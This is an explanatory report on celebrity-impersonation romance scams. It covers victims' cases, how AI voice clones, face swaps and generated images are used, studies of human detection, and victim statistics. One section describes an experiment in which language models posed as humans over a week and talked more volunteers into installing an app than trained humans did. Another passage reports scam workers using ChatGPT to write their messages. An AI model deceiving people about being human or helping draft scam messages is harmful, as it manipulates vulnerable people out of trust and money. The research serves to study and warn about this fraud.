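Three other cases are reported in less detail. Debi L., a 69-year-old woman from Louisiana, lost at least $11,000 to someone posing as Bob Dylan, whom she met through a fake social media post about the Dylan film *A Complete Unknown*. She told AARP that she wasn't much of a fan. Another victim, Diane, was mourning her boyfriend when someone posing as Keanu Reeves started talking to her in the word game Words With Friends. She lost more than $160,000 to him over three years, according to an episode of AARP's podcast. KEYT's *Elderly Woman Loses $450K in Online Romance Scam* reports that a 74-year-old woman lost $450,000, nearly all her retirement savings, to someone posing as the country singer Vince Gill. Her daughter Jessica, from Massachusetts, told the story on a podcast made by a Californian district attorney's office.

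| Star | Victim | Duration | Loss | Means of payment | Kind of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Burton | Abigail, 66, US | At least 4 months | At least $81,304 | Gift cards, cash, bitcoin and others | Recorded video |
| Brad Pitt | Anne, 53, France | About 18 months | €830,000 | Bank transfers | Edited or AI-made photos; reportedly recorded video |
| James Spader | Linda C., 66, US | About a year | Nearly $100,000 | Unclear | None known (one photo, perhaps genuine) |
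| Jon Bon Jovi | Leslie Pickett, 55, US | About 10 months | Over $10,000 | PayPal, Cash App, bitcoin | Recorded video; brief live call |
| Blake Shelton | J.R., 60s, US | Unclear | $17,500 | Wire transfers | None known |
| Bob Dylan | Debi L., 69, US | Unclear | At least $11,000 | Unclear | None known |
| Keanu Reeves | Diane, age unclear, probably US | 3 years | Over $160,000 | Unclear | Video chat and voice messages, method unclear |
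| Vince Gill | Jessica's mother, 74, probably US | About a year | $450,000 | Unclear | None known |

The victims in the table are people who told their story publicly, or whose relatives did, so they are not a representative sample. Reporters prefer large losses and striking fakes, and AARP hears from older victims because it works for older Americans. Many victims never tell anyone, and what happened to Anne after her broadcast is a good reason not to. The table can show how such a scam may go, but an average loss or typical age calculated from it would be meaningless.

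Still, these cases are enough to show that a large loss doesn't require a sophisticated fake. Pickett received the most elaborate fakes of anyone in the table and had one of the smallest losses. Linda lost about ten times as much after seeing one photograph. The size of a loss depends partly on how much the victim has or can borrow, and Anne, who lost €830,000, had a divorce settlement. Pickett lost much less but came close to losing her house.

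### Which cases have firm evidence of AI?

Pickett's case has the strongest evidence of generated video, if her account is accurate. A criminal can pass off an old interview clip as a private message, but an old clip won't show the star doing what a fan has just asked for. A lookalike could, but he would have to be very convincing and available within minutes. Generated video is a much better explanation, though this is an inference from what Pickett says she saw, as the coverage doesn't mention any independent analysis of the videos.

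The call is weaker evidence. A scammer could have used a live face swap, which puts another person's face over his own during the call, or played a few seconds of prepared video and hung up. Either would fit a short call with a bad picture. Diane's "video chat", which along with the voice messages eventually persuaded her that she was talking to Reeves, could also have been either. If her three years began before live face swaps were easy to get, a recording is more likely, but the dates are unclear.

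In Abigail's case, experts who examined the saved video for ABC7 considered AI likely.

Anne's case is the one most often used to illustrate AI romance scams, but the evidence that it involved AI is more mixed than its reputation suggests. The pictures were certainly fake. Gulf News reported that the scammers used AI image tools, and Seal's article, as Wells summarised it, mentions deepfake technology. WHEB described the hospital pictures, which made the story famous, as AI-generated, but Ouarab said the scammers had used "ridiculous photoshop tools" for them. If he is right, somebody deceived Anne by pasting Pitt's head into a picture of a hospital bed, which was already possible twenty years ago. The scammers may well have used both methods over 18 months, but Ouarab investigated the case and is the better source on the hospital pictures.

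There is no firm evidence that the scammers used AI to deceive Linda, J.R., Debi or Jessica's mother, though a chatbot could have written any of the messages. AARP tells J.R.'s story under the line "Criminals are using AI to impersonate celebrities", so a hurried reader could easily take her $17,500 loss as an example of AI fraud. As AARP describes it, the scam required only someone claiming to be Shelton's manager and an account to receive the wires.

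### From the first message to the last payment

According to AARP, these scams typically begin when a fan comments publicly on a star's social media page. A scammer replies as the star or the star's manager, thanks the fan for their support and suggests moving to WhatsApp. NBC New York's *Woman shares cautionary tale about being scammed* describes the same approach. Jane Head left a message on the verified Facebook page of NBC News correspondent Jacob Soboroff, and an impostor replied and quickly steered her to WhatsApp. Burton has seen impostors do the same to people who comment on his Instagram.

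None of these women's cases is known to have started with a comment. Anne had only just joined Instagram, Linda wrote to the impostor first, and Diane was playing a word game. Pickett got a message from a stranger's account, but it is unclear whether she had commented beforehand. Public comments give scammers a convenient list of fans, but scammers can approach people anywhere strangers can write to each other.

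The move to another channel is much more consistent across these cases. Abigail went from Messenger to WhatsApp, Pickett from Instagram to WhatsApp and Telegram, and Linda from Instagram to email, texts and phone calls. Anne's scammers used WhatsApp as well as social media. The move helps scammers because Instagram or Facebook may delete a fake profile at any time, but a scammer who already has the fan's phone number can still contact her. It also hides the conversation from other fans who might warn her.

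The scammers then show affection, often for a long time before making any serious request for money. Pickett's seven months are the clearest example. Anne's scammers proposed marriage, and she ended her real marriage for the relationship. Amy Nofziger, who runs AARP's victim support helpline, spoke to a woman whose husband had also filed for divorce, because he thought he was going to marry Jennifer Aniston. Debi later called her time with "Dylan" "an adventure", which is close to what Linda had been hoping for when she wrote to Spader.

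The scammers' stories are most alike in how they explain why a rich star needs a fan's money. In these stories, Pitt's accounts were frozen, Spader's managers controlled his money, Burton had lost properties in the fires, Reeves was in a legal battle with a former manager, and Gill was getting divorced. Each excuse explains the shortage without making the man poor, so the fan can expect him to pay her back. Several also make her feel needed, because he can't solve the problem with his own money.

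Pickett's scammer seems not to have needed such a story, at least in the published accounts, because he charged her for access instead. She paid for a meeting and a security check, much as J.R. paid to enter a contest. Such a fee is easier to believe in some ways, since stars do have security and fans do pay to meet them. But it commits the scammer to a meeting that he has to keep cancelling, and the cancellations made Pickett suspicious.

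It helps scammers to play other people as well as the star. Anne heard from Pitt's "mother" before she heard from Pitt, and Jessica found messages on her mother's phone from Gill's "daughter" as well as from Gill. In the worst example, reported by Moneywise, scammers convinced a retired teacher that he was in a relationship with a famous actress, then posed as a former FBI director and a US attorney general and told him that she had filed a complaint against him. They demanded fees to get it dropped. Frightened, he sent five cheques totalling $86,900, part of it from a loan on his truck. He died by suicide in October 2023.

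Secrecy is harder to establish than the rest of the sequence. Abigail hid her relationship from her husband, and her daughter believes the scammer groomed her to do it. Jessica learned about "Vince Gill" only when she looked at her mother's phone on Christmas morning. This suggests that her mother had kept quiet, but not that anyone had told her to. The accounts of Anne, Linda and Pickett don't mention any instruction to keep the secret. Embarrassment or a wish to protect a famous man's privacy might be enough to keep a victim quiet.

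None of these scams ended because the victim spotted a flaw in a fake. Anne saw a news photograph of Pitt with someone else, and Pickett got tired of cancelled meetings. Diane found out when a police detective came to her door. Daughters uncovered the scams against Abigail and Jessica's mother.

Even a family that spots the scam early may not be able to stop it. According to AARP, a 71-year-old Tennessee woman living on Social Security, the American state pension, is still in touch with a fake Sam Heughan, the Scottish star of *Outlander*. Her family has told her from the start that the man is a scammer, but she doesn't believe them. Her sister Becky doesn't know how much money she has sent him.

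## How does AI-generated content make a fake star convincing?

A private message from a film star ought to make a fan suspicious, because he has no obvious reason to write to her and anyone can copy his photograph. AI lets a criminal supply things that used to be hard to get: the star's voice saying something new, his face moving as he speaks, snapshots from places he has never been, and fluent, affectionate messages at any hour. The FBI's December 2024 announcement, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, covers all four. In it, the FBI warned that AI makes fraud more believable and lets criminals commit it on a larger scale. Coverage of fake stars is nearly always about believability, though the evidence for scale is at least as good.

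### How the fakes work

Voice cloning software is first trained on a large amount of speech. *When voices can be cloned*, a paper about singers, describes one system trained on 44,000 hours. From this training, the software learns how written words turn into sound and how one speaker differs from another. A part of the software called an encoder then reduces a recording of a particular person's voice to a compact description of its characteristics. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that a decoder applies this description to new text, producing a sentence in the person's voice that they never said. The decoder can also work from someone else's recorded speech, keeping the words and changing the voice. A scammer can use either method when a fan wonders why she has never heard the star speak.

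Video helps overcome a different doubt, because victims may know that anyone can steal a photograph. In a recorded clip, software can redraw the star's mouth frame by frame to fit a new soundtrack. Alternatively, someone acts out the message, and the software replaces their face with the star's but keeps their expressions and the angle of their head.

Faking a live call is harder because the software has to swap the face while the fan watches, but a live call is no longer good evidence that the face is real. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a small test of live face swaps over 108 sessions, reports that a single public photo of the person being imitated is enough to start from. Turning the head or covering part of the face can expose errors because the software has little information about what to draw, but some of these checks hardly helped in the test.

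AFP has seen a recording of one such call. The South China Morning Post's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) carried AFP's story of Maria (not her real name), a Filipino domestic worker who thought the crown prince of Dubai was courting her. On the recording, the "prince" flickered and his lips matched his words, but the voice was not the prince's. Maria believed him anyway. She may never have heard the real prince speak, so the wrong voice might not have alerted her.

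Image generators learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures and then make a new picture to fit a description or an example. The FBI's announcement mentions photos that criminals send privately to persuade a victim that she is talking to a real person, as well as forged driving licences and official credentials. A picture of the star in his kitchen suggests that the sender has more than publicity stills, and a document can make an odd payment look official. Geo News' *AI romance scam impersonating Dubai prince ensnares victims* (2026) reports that Maria paid 100,000 pesos ($1,625) for what the scammer claimed was a marriage certificate, though the coverage doesn't make clear whether he ever showed her one.

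A large language model can write the scammer's messages. It works by predicting what text should follow the text it has, so if it has the conversation so far, it can stay in character and ask about something the fan mentioned earlier, such as a sick dog. It can also translate. Bad grammar used to be a useful warning sign in a message from a supposed American actor, but the FBI says criminals now use AI to limit such errors.

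Stars are easy to copy because so many recordings of them are public. Steve Burton joined *General Hospital* in 1991 and has been on the show for most of the time since, so there are hours of footage in which he is well lit, close to the camera and speaking clearly. But cloning a voice no longer requires hours of recordings. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used about four minutes of speech per person, and *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used each speaker's answers to two prompts. With so little needed, almost anyone with a social media account can be copied. A star's main advantage to a criminal is probably that thousands of strangers already know and like the face, so one copied likeness can be used on all of them.

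### "Prove it is you"

An old and sensible test for a suspicious account is to ask for something only the real person could provide. A hypothetical fan, Ruth, has been writing for three weeks to an account in an actor's name. Her sister tells her the man is a fraud. Ruth is embarrassed, but she asks him to record a few seconds of video and say her name.

An impostor who has only old interview clips can't give Ruth the proof she asks for. He can say that his contract forbids it or that his phone is broken, and Ruth may accept that once, but each refusal makes her sister's suspicions more believable. An impostor who can generate video writes a line for the actor to say. Half an hour later, Ruth has a clip in which the actor appears to greet her by name and say he understands why she had to ask. She plays it to her sister, who now has to argue against something Ruth can see and hear. When he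 mentions money a month later, Ruth doesn't ask for proof again because she believes she already has it.

The test worked only because impostors used to fail it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, say Ruth starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the account is genuine, and that the real actor would agree to make the clip half the time. If only one impostor in 50 could produce such a clip, receiving it should raise her estimate to about 74%. If nine impostors in ten can produce it, the same clip should lower her estimate to about 6%, because an impostor would now be more likely than the real actor to send it. Ruth is in love and doesn't make this calculation, so she still treats the clip as strong evidence, which was right when such clips were hard to fake.

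The saved video in which "Burton" greets Abigail by name fits this pattern, although it isn't known whether she had asked for it. The FBI's list of ways criminals use AI in fraud includes videos made to "prove" that an online contact is a "real person". For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting, a scam in which workers use an invented persona to win someone's affection and then steer them into a fake investment. The team asked 34 of them about AI, from late 2024 into 2025, and classed brief "verification" video calls with a swapped face as routine, meaning that at least three-quarters of the interviews described them.

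### Can people hear or see the difference?

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans. In one of two tests, 304 listeners who didn't know that some of the voices were artificial heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener said "same person" about 80% of the time. They said it only about 11% of the time for two real people with similar voices, so they weren't just giving that answer for every pair.

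In the other test, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones.

Longer and less scripted clips were easier to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech, though the researchers could not cleanly separate the effect of scripting from that of clip length. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. That may help on the phone, but a recorded declaration of love is short and scripted, so it is among the hardest kinds of clip to judge.

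Listeners were worse at detecting voices that Lavan and colleagues cloned in 2024. Fifty listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second group of 50, who also heard some less convincing artificial voices, labelled 70% of the clones and 72% of the real recordings as human. The team had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips, which might have helped listeners tell them apart. But listeners in both studies knew they were supposed to judge the voices, which someone hearing a voice she loves is not trying to do. Both teams used cloning software from early 2025 or before, so today's clones are probably no easier to detect.

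The listeners in these tests didn't know the speakers, but Abigail had watched Burton for years, which might have helped her notice a fake. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test with pictures. The researchers collected photographs of 100 celebrities, most of them Hollywood actors, and had a chatbot generate a matching fake of each. They showed 115 people a mixture of the two, with the star's name on the screen, and asked whether each picture was real. Overall accuracy was 52%, no better than chance. The table gives the researchers' estimates of accuracy by how well people knew the face.

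| Picture | Viewer doesn't know the face | Viewer knows the face very well |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 59% | 79% |
| AI-generated picture | 34% | 29% |

Familiarity made people more willing to accept real photographs as real but didn't help them catch fakes. If anything, they were slightly worse at it. Similarly, Abigail could use her knowledge of Burton only to judge whether the video resembled him, and a good fake would also resemble him.

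In a further experiment, Kramer and colleagues put two photographs labelled as genuine beside each picture. Accuracy among 127 new participants rose slightly, to 58%, mostly because they caught more fakes. The pictures were still images, though, cropped to the head and shoulders, and the team had adjusted the colour and sharpness of each fake to match the real photograph.

That adjustment may explain why Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) got such a different result in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They showed 524 participants unretouched faces of invented people from five image generators. Before any training, participants judging one picture at a time were right about 78% of the time when the fakes came from GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 57% of the time when they came from a 2020 generator. The newer fakes had a polished, idealised look that people noticed. That look may be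 less of a giveaway with a film star, whose real publicity photographs are also polished and idealised.

Results from other studies of still pictures vary just as widely. In those summarised in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, people's accuracy at spotting fakes ranged from slightly below chance, among 3,002 people in several countries, to about 75%, among more than 50,000. The results depend so heavily on which fakes the researchers chose that no single percentage describes how well people can spot them.

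In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge whether videos with sound were real, using 40 clips from each of two research collections. Half the clips were fake. Participants were right 63% of the time on one collection and 60% on the other. The researchers told them the correct answer after each clip and later showed them the same clips again. Accuracy rose only to about 68%, and participants overestimated their own accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

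The study is new, but its videos are several years old, and fakes have improved since. No one in it was over 50, but most of the victims described so far were. Age may not matter much for voices, since Barrington and colleagues found that the listener's age had no effect. But Guo and colleagues found that 18- to 24-year-olds were better than older people at judging faces.

Skill at spotting one kind of fake doesn't seem to carry over to another. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people could tell real from artificial at better than chance for both faces and voices, but that there was no general ability covering both. A fan who has caught a fake photograph may still miss a fake phone call.

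### A week of chatting with a machine

None of those tests involved a relationship. Gressel and colleagues came closer. They had 22 volunteers text with each of two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers thought they were helping with research on how people form relationships online. One stranger was a person trained for six hours in techniques from scammers' playbooks, and the other was a language model set up to text like a person. Both kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic.

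On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) complied with the model's request, and about four (18%) with the human's. The volunteers also gave the model higher scores for trust, and one said of it, "She was a very good listener." They sent the model at least 70% of their messages.

Some volunteers had doubts. One suspected AI because the answers were so caring, but asked about it and accepted the partner's explanation that he was typing between work projects. When the model forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, an apology for being forgetful was enough to reassure them. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, and it sounds like how scam victims describe warning signs they had explained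 away at the time.

The comparison included only 22 people, mostly from around one university. The human partners were doing this as part of their jobs and had no experience of fraud, so the model beat beginners. The two partners also recommended different apps (the human a puzzle game, the model a productivity tool), and some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. Installing a free app is also a much smaller decision than selling a condo.

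The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now several generations old. Newer models are better at keeping a long conversation consistent, so they are less likely to be exposed by forgetting a name. It is harder to guess how the 46% would change with newer models, because it depended on how people felt about a friend they had made that week, and partly on how dull they found the other friend.

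### Does AI make people believe?

AI-generated video is probably what makes fake endorsements convincing, because a stranger scrolling past sees the star speak and has nothing else to go on. In relationship scams, however, many victims believed without any such clip. A scammer posing as Brad Pitt took €830,000 from Anne with the help of hospital pictures that an investigator described as crude photo editing, and Linda C. was won over by one photograph of James Spader in a golf shirt.

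Scammers can be just as convincing when they impersonate someone who isn't famous. FRONTLINE's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026), produced with the Associated Press, is about Hunter Bigham, a furniture sales executive in Mississippi. For more than eight years, romance scammers have used his photographs on hundreds of fake profiles. Some of them may have used AI to write their messages in recent years, but the photographs are real. By his count, the victims who have contacted him lost roughly $1.4 million in total. The scammers often say that he works on an oil rig, a low-tech way to avoid proving their identity, because a man at sea has an excuse for not meeting anyone. One woman who ran into Bigham in Palm Springs screamed at him that she had told her friend he wasn't real.

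Survey evidence also suggests that most successful scams do not use AI, or at least none that the victim notices. The Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻's *“迪拜王储”成新型电诈诱饵* (2026) reported a Gallup survey in which AI or deepfakes played a part in 12% of successful scams, well above the 2.2% of IC3 complaints that mention AI. The survey figure covers every kind of scam, so it provides little evidence about fake stars in particular.

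Perhaps AI mainly protects a belief that has already formed. Romance-baiting supports this, since workers spend weeks on friendly messages before the swapped face appears on a rare video call, when the target wants reassurance. Abigail's case fits too, because "Burton" may have been writing to her for months before the videos began. She pointed to the voice in the video when her daughter challenged her, which could suggest that the video had created her belief, but people who are challenged tend to use the best argument they have, whatever first convinced them.

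Scammers don't need AI to keep a victim convinced despite warnings, either. The Tennessee woman in the fake Sam Heughan case has continued to believe in the impostor against her family's warnings, with no known deepfake involved. A good deepfake still makes it harder for relatives to persuade a victim, because they can no longer ask why the star never shows his face and must instead explain how video can be faked to someone who may never have seen it done.

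AI may instead matter most because it lets one criminal deal with more victims. The evidence for this is about text. Gressel and colleagues mapped one compound division of about 300 people, where 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust, nearly all of it by typing. All 34 people interviewed about AI said workers used ChatGPT daily to polish their tone, translate, or draft a reply from the conversation so far. With translation, a worker can court someone in Spain without speaking Spanish.

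In those interviews, nobody reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people. Fewer than 35% of the interviews described trials in which one worker used a model to keep several conversations going at once. Cost held back full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. Senior staff also kept the final stage, getting the money, for themselves. The researchers expected prices to fall and automation to spread, which is plausible, but their interviews can't show whether this has happened since.

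When a fake star courts fans, AI voices and pictures probably serve mostly to keep the fans believing, while AI-written text mostly helps the criminal reach more people. This conclusion deserves moderate confidence because it rests on a handful of cases and on accounts from people who ran scams with invented personas rather than famous ones. An experiment could settle the question by giving some fans a personal clip and others only messages, then comparing how many believe, but it would be very hard to get ethical approval for it. Pickett's scam might be an exception, since videos made to order within minutes could well have convinced her of something that messages alone would not.

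### Looking for blinks and bad teeth

The usual advice is to look and listen for flaws in a deepfake. The FBI's *Deepfake Media Scams*, an infographic made with the bankers' foundation, lists too much or too little blinking, fake-looking hair or teeth, sound out of sync with the picture, and a flat voice. The December 2024 announcement adds distorted hands and feet, unrealistic glasses or jewellery, and lag.

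Some of these signs of a fake are out of date. Guo and colleagues examined 100 faces from GPT-5 and found no malformed teeth or odd pupils, though both had appeared in faces from some older generators. The fake prince's lips matched his words on a live call. If listeners label cloned voices human almost as often as real ones, flat delivery is a poor way to detect a clone. Listeners in Barrington's experiment also paid attention to breathing and background noise, but neither was reliable.

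Teaching people what to look for has had mixed results. In Guo's experiment, general tips on spotting fake faces left accuracy on GPT-5 pictures at about 75% and lowered it on pictures from another recent generator. Training specific to GPT-5 raised accuracy from 82% to 94%, and trained people had lost little of their skill five months later. But a fan doesn't know which software a criminal used. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners became no better at telling real voices from fake ones after brief training, though their brain responses changed. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a study of how well crowds judge deepfakes, cites earlier work in which simple strategies brought small improvements at best.

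The checklist is still useful, but only for detecting fakes. A mouth that slides off the face is good evidence of a fake, but perfect movement is no evidence that the star is real. The advice can even do harm, because a fan who has checked the teeth and the blinking may become more certain than before. Even a visible fault is easy to excuse. Pickett's video call was short and the picture was poor, as it often is on real calls.

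Some of the FBI's other suggestions work better against scammers who pose as relatives than against those who pose as celebrities. Relatives can agree on a secret word in person, but a fan who has never met the actor would be agreeing on one with the impostor. A reverse image search can reveal that a picture came from an old magazine shoot, but it may find no earlier copy of a newly generated one.

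In the same December 2024 announcement, the FBI tells people not to send money, gift cards or cryptocurrency to anyone they have met only online or over the phone. This is the advice that holds up best, and following it doesn't require judging a picture. Maria broke that rule once and lost a year's savings. She began to doubt the prince when he asked for another 60,000 pesos to book a hotel for their meeting. She then looked into his Facebook page, found that the account was registered in Nigeria, and cut off contact.

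## Who are the victims?

Most of the celebrity impersonation victims whose ages are known were women over 50, and the FBI's complaint data partly fits this. People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, but 44% of those under Confidence/Romance, and they bore 63% of the losses in that category. The averages in the table are each age group's losses divided by its complaints.

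| Age | Romance complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 393 | $3.1 million | $7,800 |
| 20–29 | 1,886 | $25.1 million | $13,300 |
| 30–39 | 2,501 | $42.5 million | $17,000 |
| 40–49 | 3,010 | $74.6 million | $24,800 |
| 50–59 | 3,745 | $131.4 million | $35,100 |
| 60 and over | 10,188 | $584.0 million | $57,300 |
| Age not given | 1,436 | $68.6 million | $47,800 |
| All | 23,159 | $929.3 million | $40,100 |

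The average loss rises with each age group. People aged 60 and over lost about 2.4 times as much per complaint as younger people who gave their age. The simpler explanation is that older people have more to lose, though it could also be that they are easier to fool. A retired woman may own her home and have savings she can empty, as the woman who sent $450,000 to a fake Vince Gill did. A 25-year-old who falls for the same scam runs out of money much sooner.

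Investment fraud supports this explanation. Older complainants lost $207,900 each in that category, about 2.5 times as much as younger ones, although many investment frauds involve no courtship. If age made people especially vulnerable to romance, the gap ought to be wider for romance scams. (Older people might still be slower to stop paying in both kinds of fraud. The figures can't rule that out.)

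The 44% probably overstates older people's share of romance scam victims, because the category also includes grandparent scams, which target older people. Still, complaints from this age group rose by 34% in 2025, and losses rose by 50%.

Among complaints that mention AI, however, people aged 60 and over filed only 3,143 of the 22,364 (14%) but bore $352.5 million of the losses (39%). That is about $112,200 per complaint, against $28,100 for everyone else. Some of the gap comes from the mix of crimes, since extortion losses are small per complaint and most extortion complainants who give an age are under 40. The FBI doesn't break down AI complaints by age and crime type together, so it is unclear how many of the 626 AI-related romance complaints came from older people. Older people's low share of AI complaints doesn't show that criminals use AI on them less, because they may be less likely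 to suspect it.

### Teenagers lose less money

The FBI also warns of "a serious rise" in cybercrime against minors, but very little of it is romance fraud for money. People aged 17 or younger filed 57 romance complaints in 2025, with losses of $75,440, or about $1,300 each. They filed 355 complaints that mention AI, with an average loss of about $360. Across all crime types, they lost $986 on average, compared with $38,500 for people aged 60 and over.

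These small sums are a bad measure of the harm, because a teenager who pays nothing can still be in serious danger. The FBI links the rise mainly to sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish someone's intimate pictures, along with cyberbullying and grooming. People under 20 made 11,316 sextortion reports, with losses of about $115 each.

Romance scammers may also want pictures rather than money from the start. *My Parents Expectations Were Overwhelming* (2026), a study of romance scams against minors in Iran, lists sexual content among the things these scammers try to get. It notes that earlier research focused on adults, particularly middle-aged women in Western countries. The victims interviewed for *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (2026) were mostly in their teens or twenties when they were scammed, and one was 14. Both studies cover romance scams in general rather than celebrity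 impersonation.

### A typical loss

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, collects its own fraud reports. It announced that romance scam losses had risen by 22% in 2025 to "$1.48 million", evidently a slip for billion, and put the loss per person at $2,020. More than 49,000 Americans reported romance scams to the agency that year, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *'I want to cry, I want to vomit'* (2026). The $2,020 can't be an average, because $1.48 billion divided among 49,000 people is about $30,000 each. AARP also gives the average as more than $30,000. The AP's own total for losses was lower, at $1.3 billion, from what it called available data.

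The $2,020 figure is almost certainly the median, so half of these victims lost less than that. The average is 15 times the median because a minority of victims lost enormous sums. Leslie Pickett's loss, one of the smallest among the celebrity impersonation cases, was still about five times the median.

AARP's *New FBI Report* cites FTC figures showing that people aged 50 and over reported $4.3 billion in losses to all kinds of fraud in 2025, compared with $2.3 billion for younger adults. This age split covers only about two-fifths of the $15.9 billion total. It shows the same pattern as the FBI's data but adds little precision.

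### Testing the stereotype

Age figures give some support to the popular image of romance scam victims as lonely older women. But the FBI publishes no breakdown by sex, and the proportion of women in studies depends heavily on how researchers recruit participants.

In *Scammed by Love*, Cole (2024) used community organisations and social media to recruit 31 Americans who had lost money to a romance scam. Of these, 27 were women and 22 had a college degree. The group's average age was 52, and its average loss was $133,647, more than four times the FTC's average. One or two huge losses could explain the high average in such a small group, but people whose lives a scam has wrecked are probably also more willing to fill in a survey about it.

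Women made up 73% of respondents in a larger survey on a victim support website. *Ranking Psychological Motives in Romance Scam Victimhood* (Dorsey, 2025), a student's summary of a later study by the psychologist Monica Whitty, reports that 60% of victims were women. Women are probably a majority of victims, but a much smaller one than the interviews and news stories suggest.

Men may also be less likely to report fraud. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, a study of older people in Japan, found that men scored as more vulnerable to scams than women, although police figures there show that women make up 65.3% of fraud victims over 65. The paper offers two possible explanations: vulnerable men may report fraud less often, and older women may more often be at home when a fraudster calls. It describes the evidence on sex differences as inconsistent, and most of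 that evidence concerns telephone and other scams rather than romance scams.

Unreported cases could be numerous enough to completely change the profile of the victims. Buchanan and Whitty (2013), in *The online dating romance scam*, cite their own national survey, which suggested that almost 230,000 people in Great Britain had fallen for a romance scammer in roughly four years. Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, identified 592 victims in one of those years. Taken at face value, these figures imply that it identified about one in a hundred of that year's victims, and those who reported may not resemble the rest.

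### What predicts who falls for it?

Buchanan and Whitty also ran the survey on the support website and another among members of a dating company's British sites. They wanted to know whether people who had fallen for a scammer differed in personality from those who hadn't. They expected victims to be lonelier, more outgoing, more agreeable, keener on new sensations, more romantic and less anxious.

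Romantic beliefs were the only factor linked to being fooled by a scammer. Of the 853 people who completed the dating-site survey, 137 said a scammer had fooled them, though most of them had lost no money. These 137 people scored higher on idealisation, the belief that the right partner and the relationship will be close to perfect. Each extra point on that scale went with about 11% higher odds of having been fooled. Among the 397 participants on the support website, each extra point went with about 25% higher odds.

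These effects are weak. The researchers' models explained roughly 3% of the variation in the first survey and 7% in the second. If a dating site warned its most romantic customers, it would needlessly worry many of them and miss many people who would be fooled.

Loneliness did not predict who was fooled in either survey. That is hard to reconcile with the stereotype of the lonely victim, and with the AP's account of why romance scams are increasing. The AP summary published by the San Mateo Daily Journal attributes the growth partly to isolation after the COVID-19 lockdowns, and cites worldwide estimates of loneliness ranging from one person in six to one in two. But if loneliness is that common, most lonely people have never sent a scammer anything.

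But the surveys don't fully rule out loneliness as a factor. Buchanan and Whitty compared victims with other online daters, who may already be lonelier than people in general. They also measured loneliness after the scam, and they excluded anyone who hadn't used a dating site because they were studying risks specific to those sites. Most of the known celebrity impersonators made contact on social media, so their victims could differ from those surveyed. Only about one in 300 of the people the dating company emailed completed the survey.

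Later research hasn't produced a stable profile either. *Romance Scams*, a paper on brain stimulation, summarises earlier work as showing that victims tend to be middle-aged, well-educated women with an impulsive and addictive disposition. But in *Who can spot an online romance scam?*, an experiment in which 261 people sorted dating profiles into real and fake, participants who were more impulsive, had weak romantic beliefs or took longer to answer did better. Both findings on impulsiveness can be true, because judging a stranger's profile is a different task from refusing someone you have talked to for months.

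People's circumstances may matter more than their character in determining who falls victim. *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud*, a Chinese study of all kinds of online fraud, found that bad life experiences and the amount of social support people had helped predict who became a victim. Victims were younger and less educated than non-victims, and there was no difference between the sexes. This is nearly the reverse of the Western picture of romance scams, probably in part because the study covers many other frauds.

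Several of the known cases involve people who were having a bad year. Dianne, who lost more than $160,000 to someone posing as Keanu Reeves, was grieving for her boyfriend. But not all victims live alone. Abigail Ruvalcaba lived with her husband, and Anne was married when "Brad Pitt" first wrote to her.

Illness can add to the risk, as Abigail's daughter believes it did in her mother's case. *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury* draws on interviews with clinicians and others who work with people with brain injuries. One described a client who liked being told that he was capable and worthy of love. Scammers also claimed to share their targets' traumas. But one therapist admitted to getting a bit "sucked in" as well, so people without brain injuries can also be vulnerable, even if they have professional training.

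Scammers have used photographs of Hunter Bigham, a furniture salesman, for years. The people who contact him include men and women, cancer survivors, a company chief executive and a retired police officer, according to FRONTLINE. At the peak, up to 15 people a day wrote to him.

### Why a message from a star is welcome

A woman who has watched the same soap opera for thirty years knows an actor's face, voice and mannerisms better than she knows most of her neighbours'. Fans can form a one-sided bond this way, which media researchers call a parasocial relationship. It is ordinary and usually harmless. She can care about the actor, and worry when he is ill, while knowing that he has never heard of her.

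Celebrity impersonators can skip most of the work that ordinary romance scammers do to make a stranger likeable, because fans already like the celebrity. The impersonator's message seems to turn a one-sided relationship into a mutual one, which fans may have imagined many times without expecting it to happen.

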